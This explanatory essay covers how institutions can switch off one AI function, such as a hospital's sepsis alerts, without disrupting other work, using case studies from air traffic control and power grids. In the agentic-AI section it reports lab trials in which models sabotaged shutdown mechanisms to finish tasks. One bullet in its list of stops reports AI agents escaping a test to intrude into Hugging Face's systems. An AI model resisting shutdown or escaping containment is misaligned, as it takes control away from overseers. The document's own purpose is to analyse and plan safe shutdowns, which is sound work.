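# Switching off one AI function in a hospital, bank, grid or government office without stopping the rest

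## What is a partial shutdown of AI, and when would an institution need one?

In a partial shutdown of AI, an institution deliberately stops using AI for one or some tasks but keeps operating, usually with the rest of its AI still running. Each task that AI does is an *AI function*, such as sorting scans by urgency or scoring a payment for fraud. Hospitals, banks, grid operators and government offices now use AI in work that cannot pause for software repairs, so switching off all their AI is seldom attractive.

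In a 2025 survey of 2,203 American hospitals, 81% used AI (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). About 73% used it to draft notes of consultations, 70% to predict risks to inpatients and 55% to help interpret medical images. Hospitals that reported any use averaged about nine of the sixteen uses listed in the survey.

Suppose a hospital runs three AI functions. One sorts incoming scans so that a radiologist sees the most urgent first. Another, a "scribe", records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note, which the clinician reviews, edits and signs (*Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*). The third predicts sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment with fluids and antibiotics saves lives. The hospital decides that it must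 switch off the sepsis function while the other two are working well and the wards are full.

### Taking out the sepsis function

Epic, the leading American supplier of electronic patient records, makes a widely used sepsis model. Its second version gives every patient a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes, and a score above the hospital's chosen threshold alerts a clinician. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested this version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. At the threshold that Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model caught 62% of sepsis cases, with a median warning of two hours, and produced about six false alerts for every true one. When they judged each prediction separately, which is closer to what a ward nurse experiences, the ratio was about 24 to one.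 They used the general version of the model, and tuning it to local patients would probably have improved it.

An institution can have good grounds to stop a useful AI function that has become a nuisance, long before anyone has proved it faulty. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan paused the alerts from Epic's sepsis model in April 2020, less than a month after its first Covid-19 admission, because nurses complained of too many. Across the 24 hospitals in the study, daily alerts rose by 43% in the three weeks after the first Covid case, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell by 35%. This rise does not establish whether the model was wrong, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, the remaining patients were sicker, and the study did not measure accuracy.

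Michigan was the *deployer*, the institution that uses an AI system, and Epic was the *provider*, the company that supplies it. The *fallback* is whatever does the job once the function is off. Before models like Epic's, hospitals screened for sepsis with fixed rules that count abnormal signs such as fever and a fast pulse. Those rules could serve as the fallback, as could an older model, another supplier's product or a nurse with a checklist. While the fallback runs, the ward is in a *degraded mode*, a planned way of working at reduced speed, volume or quality while a normal component is missing. The ward must still deliver a *minimum service*, the least that the institution must provide during an interruption. In this case, somebody must check each patient at risk often enough to catch sepsis while treatment can help. A shutdown is *graceful* if work that depends on the function slows or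 shrinks in a planned way and essential service continues.

A *buffer* is stored work, stock or time that lets dependent processes carry on before a loss affects them. A radiology department with a morning's scans already sorted has a morning's buffer. The sepsis function has almost none. Its scores are at most 15 minutes old, and 72% of the sepsis cases that Tuttle and colleagues studied began within the first twelve hours of the stay. A shutdown can also interrupt *work in progress*, the tasks that a function has begun but not finished, including instructions already on their way to other systems. If the model goes off at ten o'clock, an alert from two minutes earlier may be unopened, and somebody has to decide whether it is still valid.

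If nobody tells the nurses that the alerts are off, they may see no alerts and assume their patients are well. That would start a *cascading failure*, which spreads because the loss of one part overloads or misleads others.

Switching off an AI function can mean stopping the model or only hiding its output. During the Boston study, the model ran in "silent" mode, producing scores that no clinician saw. A hospital that withdraws alerts this way keeps a record it can use to decide whether to restore the function.

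### Outages and full shutdowns

An outage can leave a ward in the same position as a deliberate withdrawal, without alerts and needing a fallback. But whoever decides on a withdrawal can choose the hour, prepare the fallback and warn the staff. When a provider withdraws a model, the institution using it may get no more notice than it would of an outage, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026, when a US government order led the company to withdraw two Claude models from everyone.

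A full shutdown turns off all the AI in the institution, including the functions that are working properly, but it requires less knowledge of the systems. A partial shutdown works only if the hospital knows where one function ends and the next begins. This is easier when the functions come from separate suppliers. Richwine and colleagues found that 73% of hospitals that use AI on medical images get it only from sources other than the company that supplies their patient-record system, whereas 67% of those that use AI for discharge summaries get it from that company alone. A scan sorter and a sepsis model are therefore quite likely to come under different contracts. Two functions from one supplier may share a model or a data connection, in which case switching off one can also stop the other.

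An institution also has to know which AI tools it is running. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), recommends that each hospital keep a searchable inventory of its clinical AI tools that records who is accountable for each. It recommends that each tool have a "business owner" who understands the clinical work and a "technology owner" who understands the tool, even if an outside company supplies it, with a separate team overseeing both. It also recommends plans for pausing or decommissioning a tool in an emergency. According to the paper, clear accountability for individual tools is often lacking in practice.

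### Who orders a stop, and why

The deployer is the obvious candidate to carry out a shutdown, and hospitals seem to be preparing for the role. *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that health IT leaders, including Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, say they now design a tool's off switch before launch. Many withdrawals are unrelated to danger. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) describes hospitals that dropped tools because patients ignored them or because Epic had made them redundant. Its list includes Baptist Health's virtual navigator and Renown's AI fall cameras.

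Others can order a stop over the deployer's head, or force one on it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how institutions halt machines that are already running, collects cases of most kinds:

- **Provider, misbehaviour.** Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, within a day, after it began to produce racist and antisemitic messages.
- **Regulator, error.** California suspended the driverless permits of the taxi company Cruise in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.
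- **Court, legal order.** A Brazilian court in 2022 ordered a halt to facial recognition in the São Paulo metro, one function of a large transport system.
- **Victim, security breach.** In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and stopped an intrusion into its systems that turned out to come from OpenAI's own agents, which had escaped a test.
- **Business partner, contract dispute.** LinkedIn blocked the firm hiQ from harvesting its pages by software. After more than five years of litigation a court upheld LinkedIn's contract terms, and hiQ accepted a permanent ban. The software was a scraper and not an AI model, but a supplier could cut off an AI function on similar grounds.

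Perez also examined 1,213 harmful incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, and found no stop in 972 of them. Of the 241 stops, private organisations' own decisions account for 76, agencies and executives for 58, courts for 41, platforms or cloud companies for 34, and technical cut-offs inside the system for only 32. These numbers are approximate, because two language models did the first coding and agreed on what had stopped the system in only about 80% of incidents. The catalogue records harms that reached the public, so it includes few quiet withdrawals like those in Bruce's list, and private organisations very probably order a larger share of all stops than the count suggests.

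### Four kinds of stop

The right way to stop a machine depends on what the stop itself will do, and Perez distinguishes four cases.

The danger on an escalator is visible, anyone may press the red button, and stopping is generally safe. Even so, people can stop an escalator too late or without need. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. A needless emergency stop can also injure riders.

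In a process plant, such as a refinery, stopping abruptly is dangerous. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and cutting the power may release them. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order, with automatic valves and relief systems as backup. California's refinery rules let any employee recommend a "partial or complete shutdown" and let the operator in charge order one, so industrial law already recognizes partial shutdowns.

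Trains share track, so when one stops, it endangers the train behind it, which must stop too. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of a stalled train to go back at least three-quarters of a mile and place small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop, and if no further signal followed, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal. A stopped train also has to be kept from rolling away. At Lac-Mégantic in Quebec in 2013, firefighters shut down the locomotive of a parked oil train to put out a fire, which left nothing to supply the air brakes. The train rolled into the town and 47 people died.

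The fourth case is agentic AI. An *agent* is an AI system that produces text and also acts through tools, accounts and other software. The developer, the deployer and the company that runs the servers can each stop only part of an agent, so its activity may continue in one place after being halted in another. Stopping an agent also doesn't cancel the tasks it has already scheduled or recall the messages it has already sent.

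An agent may also work around the stop, though the evidence on how often is mixed. Perez cites laboratory trials in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. In a test built from ordinary, harmless situations, the rate of resistance to shutdown was about 16%, and only two of the 1,213 recorded incidents involved anything like it. An institution can still stop the action whatever the model produces, because the model only emits a request and conventional software needs a password or key to carry it out, which the institution can revoke. The division of control is probably the more pressing difficulty for most institutions.

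The hospital has AI functions of both kinds. The scribe is closest to the escalator, because the doctor is already in the room, is responsible for the note, and can type it. If the clinic has booked shorter appointments because of the scribe, losing it causes problems, but they show at once and the people affected understand them. Scan sorting resembles the railway. When the software is switched off, every scan stays in the queue, but the order in which radiology reads them changes, and that soon affects the emergency department and the operating theatres.

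Stopping the sepsis function is more like stopping the plant, because the order of steps matters. Before anyone switches off the alerts, the fallback has to be working and the staff have to know about the stop. Afterwards, someone must clear the alerts still open. If the alerts stop first, the ward falls quiet and people may take the quiet as good news, the reverse of what engine drivers learned from the 1898 rule book. Michigan complicates this, because the flood of alerts there was itself the hazard, the nurses could see it, and the pause looked more like pressing the red button. The kind of stop depends on both the software and the work around it, and stopping is harder for a hospital that has dropped its routine sepsis checks since it bought the model.

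None of the three functions is an agent, but future ones may be. In the survey by Richwine and colleagues, 53% of hospitals used AI in scheduling, 42% to write messages to patients and 30% to prepare requests for insurers' approval. These figures don't show how much of this software acts without a person's consent. Where it does, the bookings and requests it has already made remain after the hospital stops it, and some of them are in insurers' computers, which the hospital can't switch off.

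### Being able to stop, and being willing to

The *ability to revoke* is the practical power to withdraw an AI function in time and without excessive harm or expense, as distinct from the legal right to do so. A hospital may have that right and still be unable to withdraw a function on a Saturday night with half the staff. Institutions that have the power don't always use it. Of the 972 incidents that were not stopped, Perez judged that a stop was available but unused in 340. In the other 632, a stop was possible but the means or the authority was missing. American courts kept using COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, for years after critics had documented its errors and racial skew. According to Perez, this happened because the courts had made it part of their routine without giving anyone the task of reviewing or withdrawing it.

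Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that dependence on AI could gradually reduce human agency without any single disaster. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. They add that delegation does not have this effect as long as people keep real options for replacing what they have delegated, a condition that applies to a hospital as much as to a civilisation. Any institution that uses AI in work it cannot stop therefore faces two questions: can it remove one AI function safely, and does relying on that function make it less likely that anyone will remove it?

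## Why can removing one AI function make other work fail?

When a hospital switches off the AI that sorts its scans, other work can fail even though it still has its scanners, radiologists and scans. This happens because people and software elsewhere in the hospital had come to rely on the AI's output or on the pace it allowed. The simplest way for failures to spread is through a queue.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

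Suppose an office receives *a* cases a day. It can handle *n* a day with its AI function running and only *f* with the fallback. While the function is off, the backlog grows by *a* − *f* cases a day. When the function returns, the office has *n* − *a* cases a day of spare capacity with which to catch up. After an interruption of *d* days, catching up therefore takes

*d* × (*a* − *f*) / (*n* − *a*) days.

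An office might receive 1,000 new cases a day, 400 of them urgent. Its staff can handle 400 cases a day unaided and 1,100 with AI. If the AI function is off for five days, 5 × 600 = 3,000 cases build up. Once the function is restored, the office can reduce the backlog by only 100 cases a day, so recovery takes 30 days. With a normal capacity of 1,300, it would take ten. An office that used AI to trim its capacity to just above demand therefore has no trouble on an ordinary day but recovers slowly after every interruption.

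The order in which staff take cases matters at least as much as the size of the backlog. If they take urgent cases first, their capacity of 400 a day exactly matches the 400 urgent arrivals, and no urgent case waits. If the same staff work through the same backlog in order of arrival, an urgent case that comes in at the end of the second day has 1,200 others ahead of it and waits three days.

This result leaves no margin. With 450 urgent cases a day, staff would hold over 50 every evening, and some routine cases become urgent while they wait. Staff also have to know which cases are urgent. If the missing function did the sorting, they must sort 1,000 cases by hand, which leaves them time to handle fewer than 400. A hospital planning to withdraw its scan sorter probably needs a crude substitute rule ready beforehand, such as reading everything from the emergency department first.

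When the fallback is too slow for any ordering of the work to help, the remaining option is to reduce *a*, the work coming in, as British air traffic controllers had to do in 2023.

### The UK air traffic failure of 28 August 2023

The system that failed was conventional software, not AI. The case is useful because investigators reconstructed it almost minute by minute, and because the work had to continue without an automatic function.

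NATS, the company that controls air traffic over most of the UK, used a program called FPRSA-R to process flight plans from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. The program extracted the part of each route that lay in UK airspace and passed it on for display to controllers. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, explains how the program failed. At 08:32 on a bank holiday Monday, it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route involved two navigation points with the same code, DVL: Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The program confused them and calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it. It then shut itself down, as its designers intended, to keep bad data from reaching controllers. The backup processed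 the same plan and shut down too, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

The controllers' system always held the next four hours of flight data, which gave NATS a buffer. As a fallback, staff could type plans in by hand, but with seven terminals they could enter only about 60 an hour, while the program handled 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour.

The buffer also gave staff less time than its four hours suggested. Aircraft change speed, height and route, so the stored data began to go out of date immediately, and staff had to type in the corrections. NATS told the panel that after about two hours the changes would come faster than staff could enter them, however many hours of data the system held. Restrictions began at 11:00, two and a half hours in, with a limit of 360 flights an hour across UK airspace. NATS's final investigation found that some of its staff had expected restrictions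 only towards the end of the four hours. NATS cut the limit to 60 at about 12:30 and to 30 at 13:00. Staff also let through 365 flights above the limits where they judged it safe.

Airlines and airports could also have used the buffer if they had known it was running down. Their first chance to question NATS directly was a conference call at about 11:45, more than three hours after the failure. Several smaller companies learned of the problem from the news. Most of those the panel interviewed said an earlier warning would have made a considerable difference.

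NATS kept the service safe by cutting arrivals to match the fallback, and neither review found a safety incident resulting from the failure. Travellers, however, faced cancellations and delays. In a preliminary report a week later, NATS (2023) said that probably more than 1,500 flights were cancelled that Monday. It counted 5,592 flights in UK airspace against a forecast of 7,536, and 575 of the flights that operated were delayed. The CAA panel estimated that the failure affected over 700,000 people, about 300,000 of them through cancellations, and cost £75 million to £100 million in total.

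The recovery closely follows the backlog formula. Once engineers had the program running again at 14:27, it processed the next four hours of flight plans in about nine minutes, because its capacity was many times the demand. NATS lifted the last restriction at 18:03. But stranded passengers needed seats on aircraft that were already nearly full for the holiday, so the airlines' spare capacity, *n* − *a*, was tiny, and the last travellers got home at the end of the week. Some capacity went unused that evening because airlines had already cancelled flights without knowing when the restrictions would end. At 20:30, Gatwick expected four arrivals an hour instead of the usual 20 or so.

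NATS calculated that a larger fallback, with about 200 more staff on duty around the clock for the busiest seven months, could replace 80% of the program's capacity. It would cost £10.75 million a year and lead to more typing errors. The panel agreed that neither safety nor cost justified this. Many institutions will reach the same conclusion about their AI functions, and they will then need a plan for turning work away.

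### Users that nobody recorded

Trouble is harder to foresee when other systems use a function's output without its owners' knowledge. Suppose a hospital's bed managers have started using an AI model's sepsis score to decide which patients can leave intensive care, and a programmer has fed it into a staffing forecast, without telling the team that runs the model. When that team switches the model off, the forecasting program may crash, which somebody will notice. It may instead keep using the last score it received, or treat a missing score as zero. Because a zero means a healthy patient, the forecast could then lead the hospital to move nurses away from the ward that has just lost its sepsis alerts.

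NATS ran into this difficulty even though it keeps far better records than most hospitals. It operates around 270 systems and documents each of them, but its final investigation concluded that constant upgrades made it "effectively impossible" to keep an overall map up to date. During the failure, staff were unsure which networks were connected to which system. NATS classed this as a minor finding, but the CAA panel called it a major one. The panel seems right, given how the repair went. NATS's engineers knew FPRSA-R well and also knew the message system that fed it, but only the manufacturer of both understood how the two behaved together. NATS took more than four hours to ask the manufacturer for help, and the manufacturer then found the solution within about half an hour.

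The Duke University white paper's inventory of clinical AI tools, with an accountable owner for each, would show only some of the work that depends on each tool. The owner of the sepsis model may not know that the staffing forecast uses its output. To support a partial shutdown, the inventory would also have to list who and what uses each output.

### When the function was also the alarm

Some AI functions do a job and also provide the evidence that the job is going badly. A bank's fraud model scores each payment, and its managers may learn of a new wave of fraud from a jump in the daily number of high scores. If the bank withdraws the model, that number drops to zero while the fraud continues. The bank loses some protection and can no longer use the scores to see how much that loss matters. It needs a measure that doesn't depend on the model, such as customers' reports of payments they never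 made.

In the loop that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, a failure that damages communication or monitoring slows the response, which lets the original failure grow. The NATS failure includes two small examples of repair tools that depended on the system being repaired. The central tool that engineers normally use to restart systems could not control FPRSA-R while both of its servers were in maintenance mode, a situation that nobody had tested when NATS installed it. An engineer got in another way, so this caused no delay. However, the server that staff had started could not verify the engineer's correct password, because the password database was only on the other server. According to NATS, this caused part of a 26-minute delay.

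### Everyone falls back on the same people

A fallback that works for one department can fail when several need it at once. Radiology, the emergency department and the pharmacy may each plan to call in the same few experienced nurses if their software fails. Companies can have this problem too. If a provider withdraws a model, every customer that named the same backup supplier will turn to it at the same time, but that supplier planned its capacity for its own customers. A hotel room and a later flight are a sensible fallback for one stranded air passenger, but when many were stranded in August 2023, the hotels near the airports and the alternative flights soon filled up.

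The backup for FPRSA-R was a different case of shared dependence. It had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, which protected it against a fire or a broken machine. But it ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so a flight plan that stopped one copy would also stop the other. Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*. An institution that replaces one AI product with another may unknowingly face the same risk if both run on the same underlying model.

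Physicists have studied how overload spreads from one part of a network to the rest. Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, published the standard simple model in 2002. Their network consists of points, called nodes, joined by links. At each step every node sends one unit of something, such as energy or data, to every other node by the shortest path. The *load* L on a node is the number of shortest paths that pass through it. Its *capacity* C is the most it can carry, and the model sets this a fixed proportion above the normal load:

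C = (1 + α) × L

The tolerance α is the spare margin, so α = 0.2 means 20% more capacity than the node normally needs. The simulation begins by removing one node. Traffic that used to pass through it takes new shortest paths, which changes the loads on other nodes. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails, traffic reroutes again, and this repeats until no remaining node is overloaded.

In a simplified example, three teams each review 100 suspicious payments a day and can manage up to 120. If one team stops and the other two split its work, they have 150 each and are overloaded. With six such teams, if one stops, the other five have 120 each, which they can just manage.

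In Motter and Lai's simulations, the damage depended on which node was removed first. They built networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes carried far more traffic than the rest. Removing a node at random usually had little effect, because most nodes were minor. When each node had 20% spare capacity, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes set off a cascade that disabled or cut off more than 3,000 others. Doubling every node's capacity still left a loss of over 20%. A network in which every node had exactly three links suffered no cascade, even with only 5% spare capacity. For an institution, this suggests that the number of AI functions matters less than whether a great deal of work passes through one of them.

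A node's load alone doesn't reliably predict how much damage its loss will cause. *Predicting the cascading dynamics in complex networks* (2022) modelled a standard test grid with 118 nodes and compared two nodes with similar loads. Losing one brought down nearly 40% of the network, while losing the other brought down only a few nodes. Overloads can also appear far from the original failure. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) simulated the British high-voltage grid and found that losing a single line caused overloads in distant parts of the country. A department that checks only its immediate neighbours before switching off an AI function could therefore miss failures farther away.

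The model fits offices and hospitals only loosely. Its nodes work perfectly up to their limit and then drop out permanently, whereas an overloaded team slows down, makes more mistakes, and can ask for help or refuse work. Its numbers therefore can't be used to forecast what would happen in a real institution, but the mechanism still fairly describes what happens when several groups plan to use the same spare capacity.

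Motter, in *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, found that deliberately removing more nodes right after the first ones fail can limit a cascade. Lightly loaded nodes at the edge of the network create more traffic than they carry for others, so removing them relieves the nodes that keep the network connected. Motter gave each node capacity for one and a half times its normal load, then started a cascade by removing the busiest 0.1% of nodes. About 60% of the network remained connected after a well-chosen number of deliberate removals, compared with about 6% without any defence. Removing many more nodes suppressed the cascade further, but the removals then caused nearly all the damage.

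Power companies cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid, and NATS kept aircraft on the ground for a similar reason. The same principle may apply to AI functions. A hospital that has lost its sepsis alerts needs its nurses at the bedside. If another AI function drafts messages that those nurses must check, the hospital may want to switch that off too until the ward has caught up.

### Work left half done

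When an AI function is switched off, the tasks it was working on stay half-finished. Suppose a hospital switches off a function while it is preparing requests for insurers' approval. Some requests have been sent, others are still drafts, and a few may have reached the insurer without confirmation. The clerk who takes over can resend the unconfirmed requests and risk duplicates, or leave them and risk a patient arriving for an operation that no insurer has approved. Recovery is harder when an agent has been changing records in several systems, which is why software designers plan for tasks being interrupted.

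When the program stopped on 28 August 2023, most of that day's eastbound transatlantic flights had already taken off, and the restrictions applied only to departures from European airports. NATS had to accept these aircraft whether or not it had good data on them, so its staff entered the details of the flights closest to UK airspace first and left those still on the ground until later.

The faulty flight plan prolonged the failure by hours because it remained an unfinished task. Engineers created a holding queue to stop new messages from reaching FPRSA-R, but the faulty plan was already in a different queue. That queue would release a message only after FPRSA-R had confirmed processing it, and FPRSA-R shut down each time before it could confirm. Every time the engineers reconnected the two systems, the plan went through again and caused another shutdown. NATS found that staff believed no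 data was getting through, so they had ruled out a single bad plan and looked for more complicated faults. Moving the plan into the holding queue solved the problem. Airlines had changed so many plans during the disruption that staff had to reconcile the data afterwards.

### Tight coupling

Losing a function can do great damage in one workplace and hardly any in another. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known explanation after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) classifies systems by two properties. In a *complex* system, parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot easily see or foresee, often because the parts share a component or because information about them is indirect. In a *tightly coupled* system, work cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, only one method will reach the goal, and there is little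 slack in supplies, equipment or staff. Perrow argues that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into a large accident. He calls such accidents "normal" because they result from these properties of the system, even if they are rare.

Coupling is the more useful of the two ideas for planning a shutdown. A loosely coupled office can often improvise, because delays are tolerable and somebody usually knows another way to do the job. In a tightly coupled system, buffers and substitutes exist only if someone designed them in. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, judges in its summary of *Normal Accidents* that many healthcare organisations are complex in Perrow's sense but that only hospitals are tightly coupled. Even within a hospital, the degree varies. A doctor whose AI scribe fails can write the note that evening, but sepsis treatment cannot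 wait that long. AI can also tighten coupling if managers respond to its speed by removing the spare time and staff that once absorbed delays.

Perrow also argued, according to Princeton University Press's summary, that safety precautions make a system more complex and so may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown. The NATS failure fits this argument well, because the shutdown that protected controllers from bad data, the backup that took over at once and the queue that never lost a message together stopped the service, although each worked as designed.

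Critics of Perrow mainly dispute his conclusion. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a critique from MIT, accepts that the difficulties he describes are real but calls his theory "unnecessarily pessimistic" about dealing with them, and proposes an approach to safety that treats the system as a whole. Perrow's own book gives some support to this view by citing air traffic control as a system in which better organisation and technology had reduced both complexity and coupling.

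The events of 2023 mostly support the critics. NATS's design document had covered duplicate navigation points, but the manufacturer left that logic out of the code by mistake. The trigger was still hard to predict, since it needed six conditions at once and had not occurred in more than 15 million flight plans. The effects also resulted partly from the system's design. NATS argued that the program could not safely set the faulty plan aside because it could not determine whether one plan was affected or many. After long discussions, the CAA panel still held that the system should have been able to isolate such data, which would have let it keep processing other flights.

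## How do power grids drop part of their load to save the rest?

When a large power station fails, a power grid can cut off some customers within seconds so that the others keep their supply. Engineers call this *load shedding*, where "load" means the power customers draw. Grid companies decide long in advance who will lose power and at what point, and automatic switches carry out the decision. Load shedding worked in Spain and Portugal in 2021 but failed there in 2025.

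### Why a grid has only seconds

The wires of a grid store almost no electricity, so power stations must produce as much as customers use at every moment. In a conventional station a turbine spins a generator, and all such generators on a connected network turn in step. In Europe they produce alternating current at 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). If one large station fails, the generators in the others must deliver more power than their turbines supply. The extra energy comes from the spin of the machines, so they slow down and the frequency falls. A falling frequency means demand exceeds supply.

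At the start, the frequency falls each second by

*f*₀ × Δ*P* / (2*H*).

Here *f*₀ is the normal frequency and Δ*P* is the shortfall as a share of the generating capacity that is running. *H*, the inertia constant, is how many seconds the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full output. With a 10% shortfall and an *H* of four seconds, the frequency of a 50 Hz grid falls by 50 × 0.1 / 8 = 0.625 Hz a second, or 1 Hz in 1.6 seconds.

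Calculating from the energy stored in the spinning machines gives the same answer. That energy depends on the square of their speed, so slowing by 2%, from 50 to 49 Hz, releases about 4% of it. If the machines store four seconds' worth of full output, 4% is 0.16 seconds' worth, enough to cover a 10% shortfall for 1.6 seconds. Solar panels and most wind turbines connect to the grid through electronics and add little inertia. If *H* were two seconds, the same drop in frequency would take 0.8 seconds.

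Power stations raise their output automatically as the frequency drops, but a large shortfall in supply can lower the frequency faster than they can respond. If it falls too far, stations disconnect to protect their machinery, which deepens the shortfall. Someone has to choose in advance which towns to disconnect, because people can't make that decision in 1.6 seconds.

### Shedding load in stages

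The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), a code for electricity emergencies, specifies when automatic shedding must start and how much it must cut. At the end of 2020 it set these requirements:

| Network | First cut | Total cut by the last required step | Minimum number of steps | Largest single step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Europe | 5% of load at 49 Hz | 45% at 48 Hz | 6 | 10% |
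| Nordic countries | 5% at 48.7–48.8 Hz | 30% at 48 Hz | 2 | 15% |
| Great Britain | 5% at 48.8 Hz | 50% at 48 Hz | 4 | 10% |
| Ireland | 6% at 48.85 Hz | 60% at 48.5 Hz | 6 | 12% |

A continental grid could meet these rules with six evenly spaced cuts, disconnecting a total of 5% of load at 49 Hz, 13% at 48.8 Hz, 21% at 48.6 Hz and so on. With the 10% shortfall, the frequency reaches 49 Hz after 1.6 seconds. The first cut halves the shortfall, so the frequency falls half as fast and reaches 48.8 Hz about 0.6 seconds later. The second cut brings the total to 13%, slightly more than necessary, so the frequency begins to recover and the other 87% of the load keeps its power throughout. In practice, the switches take a fraction of a second to operate, but the power stations' own response helps.

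Grid operators cut load in stages because cutting too much is also dangerous. ENTSO-E's *Technical background for LFDD* (2014), a design paper from the association of European grid operators, warns that overcompensation and overvoltage can cause a further loss of generation.

Under the European Commission's code, storage plants that are drawing power, such as pumps filling a reservoir, must switch to generating or disconnect before general load shedding begins. Certain "high priority" users have special conditions for disconnection and reconnection. The code also requires grid companies to add no deliberate delay to the automatic switches. Each switch can act on the frequency at its own substation, without a control room instruction or a working telephone line, because the frequency is normally almost the same across the network.

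The operator may also order manual cuts, for example to relieve an overloaded line. It does not need permission first, but within 30 days it must prepare a report for the regulator explaining why it acted and what happened.

A list of what to cut can go out of date. A district with many rooftop solar panels may draw little power from the grid at noon, or even supply it, so disconnecting the district then saves little or nothing. EPRI, an American research institute, reports in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) that shedding schemes around the world have tended to cut less load than planned over the last five years. Many operators used to check the available load only once a year or less, and some now display it live in the control room. A hospital's list of AI functions to switch off first could also go out of date if staff start using a tool listed as minor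 for something urgent.

### Splitting the grid into islands

If part of a grid separates from the rest, it can keep running as an *island* by balancing its own supply and demand. On 24 July 2021, a fire in southern France knocked out two power lines while 2,400 megawatts (MW) were flowing south. Spain and Portugal split from the European grid, and voltage fluctuations then disconnected about 2,700 MW of their own generation, according to a presentation by ENTSO-E. Automatic shedding cut off some customers, and the peninsula's grid kept running. It reconnected to the European grid after about an hour, according to ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators.

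### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Four years later the same defence failed, and more than 50 million people lost power. The cause was excessive voltage, which load shedding can make worse.

*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that coils and capacitors in the grid store energy and return it twice in every cycle. Engineers call this back-and-forth flow *reactive power*. It does no useful work, but equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Lines that carry little current also raise the voltage. Reactive power cannot travel far, so each region needs its own means of control.

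Around noon, wind and solar plants supplied about 70% of Spain's generation, much of it in the south-west, where few conventional stations were available to control voltage. Power and voltage began to swing back and forth at 12:03 and again at 12:19. Operators damped these oscillations by reconnecting lines, reducing exports to France and disconnecting some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, but these measures also raised the voltage.

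From 12:32:00 the voltage rose again as large renewable plants reduced their output. Spanish rules had these plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they generated, so they absorbed less just as the grid needed them to absorb more. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW more across several provinces in the next two seconds. Each loss raised the voltage further, which caused more generation to disconnect.

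By 12:33:19 so much generation had been lost that the frequency was falling too, and Spain and Portugal were losing synchronization with the rest of Europe. Load shedding started, but the frequency in Portugal fell by more than 1.5 Hz a second, according to INESC TEC (2025), a Portuguese research institute. At that rate, the frequency passes through every load-shedding step from 49 to 48 Hz in less than 0.7 seconds. The alternating-current lines to France disconnected at 12:33:21. A direct-current link kept exporting power until 12:33:24 because operators had set it, during the oscillations, to carry a constant amount.

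ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official European investigation, concludes that load shedding was activated but could not stop a blackout of this kind. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the full report, says the schemes worked as designed but were meant mainly for shortages of generation. Bialek adds that shedding made the overvoltage worse, because the disconnected customers had been absorbing reactive power and their lines now carried less current. The investigators also found that blocking the shedding would not have saved the grid. By the time shedding began, the collapse had probably gone too far for any automatic cut in demand to help.

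The panel found no single cause. Its simulations indicate that more reactive power control in reserve could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. When the voltage began its final rise, only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time. France can connect about half of its reactors automatically. EPRI describes a long fault in Sweden in 2022 during which 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession and helped to prevent a collapse.

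The companies involved disagree about who should have prevented it. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, said its reactors had worked correctly but could not replace the continuous control that certain generators were required to provide. EPRI, in a review paid for by two large Spanish power companies, put more weight on weak voltage control across the grid and on the operator's more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. The panel's findings support parts of both accounts. Several large conventional generators fell short of the required reactive power, and the rules imposed no financial penalty for this. Some plants also disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated.

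Spain has since paid for a larger margin by running its grid in a "reinforced" way meant to strengthen voltage control. This had cost €711 million by the end of April 2026, according to pv magazine's *An uncomfortable truth* (2026). By May, plants with a combined capacity of 14.5 gigawatts, including 6 gigawatts of renewables, were offering to adjust their reactive power to hold a set voltage.

### Restarting a dead grid

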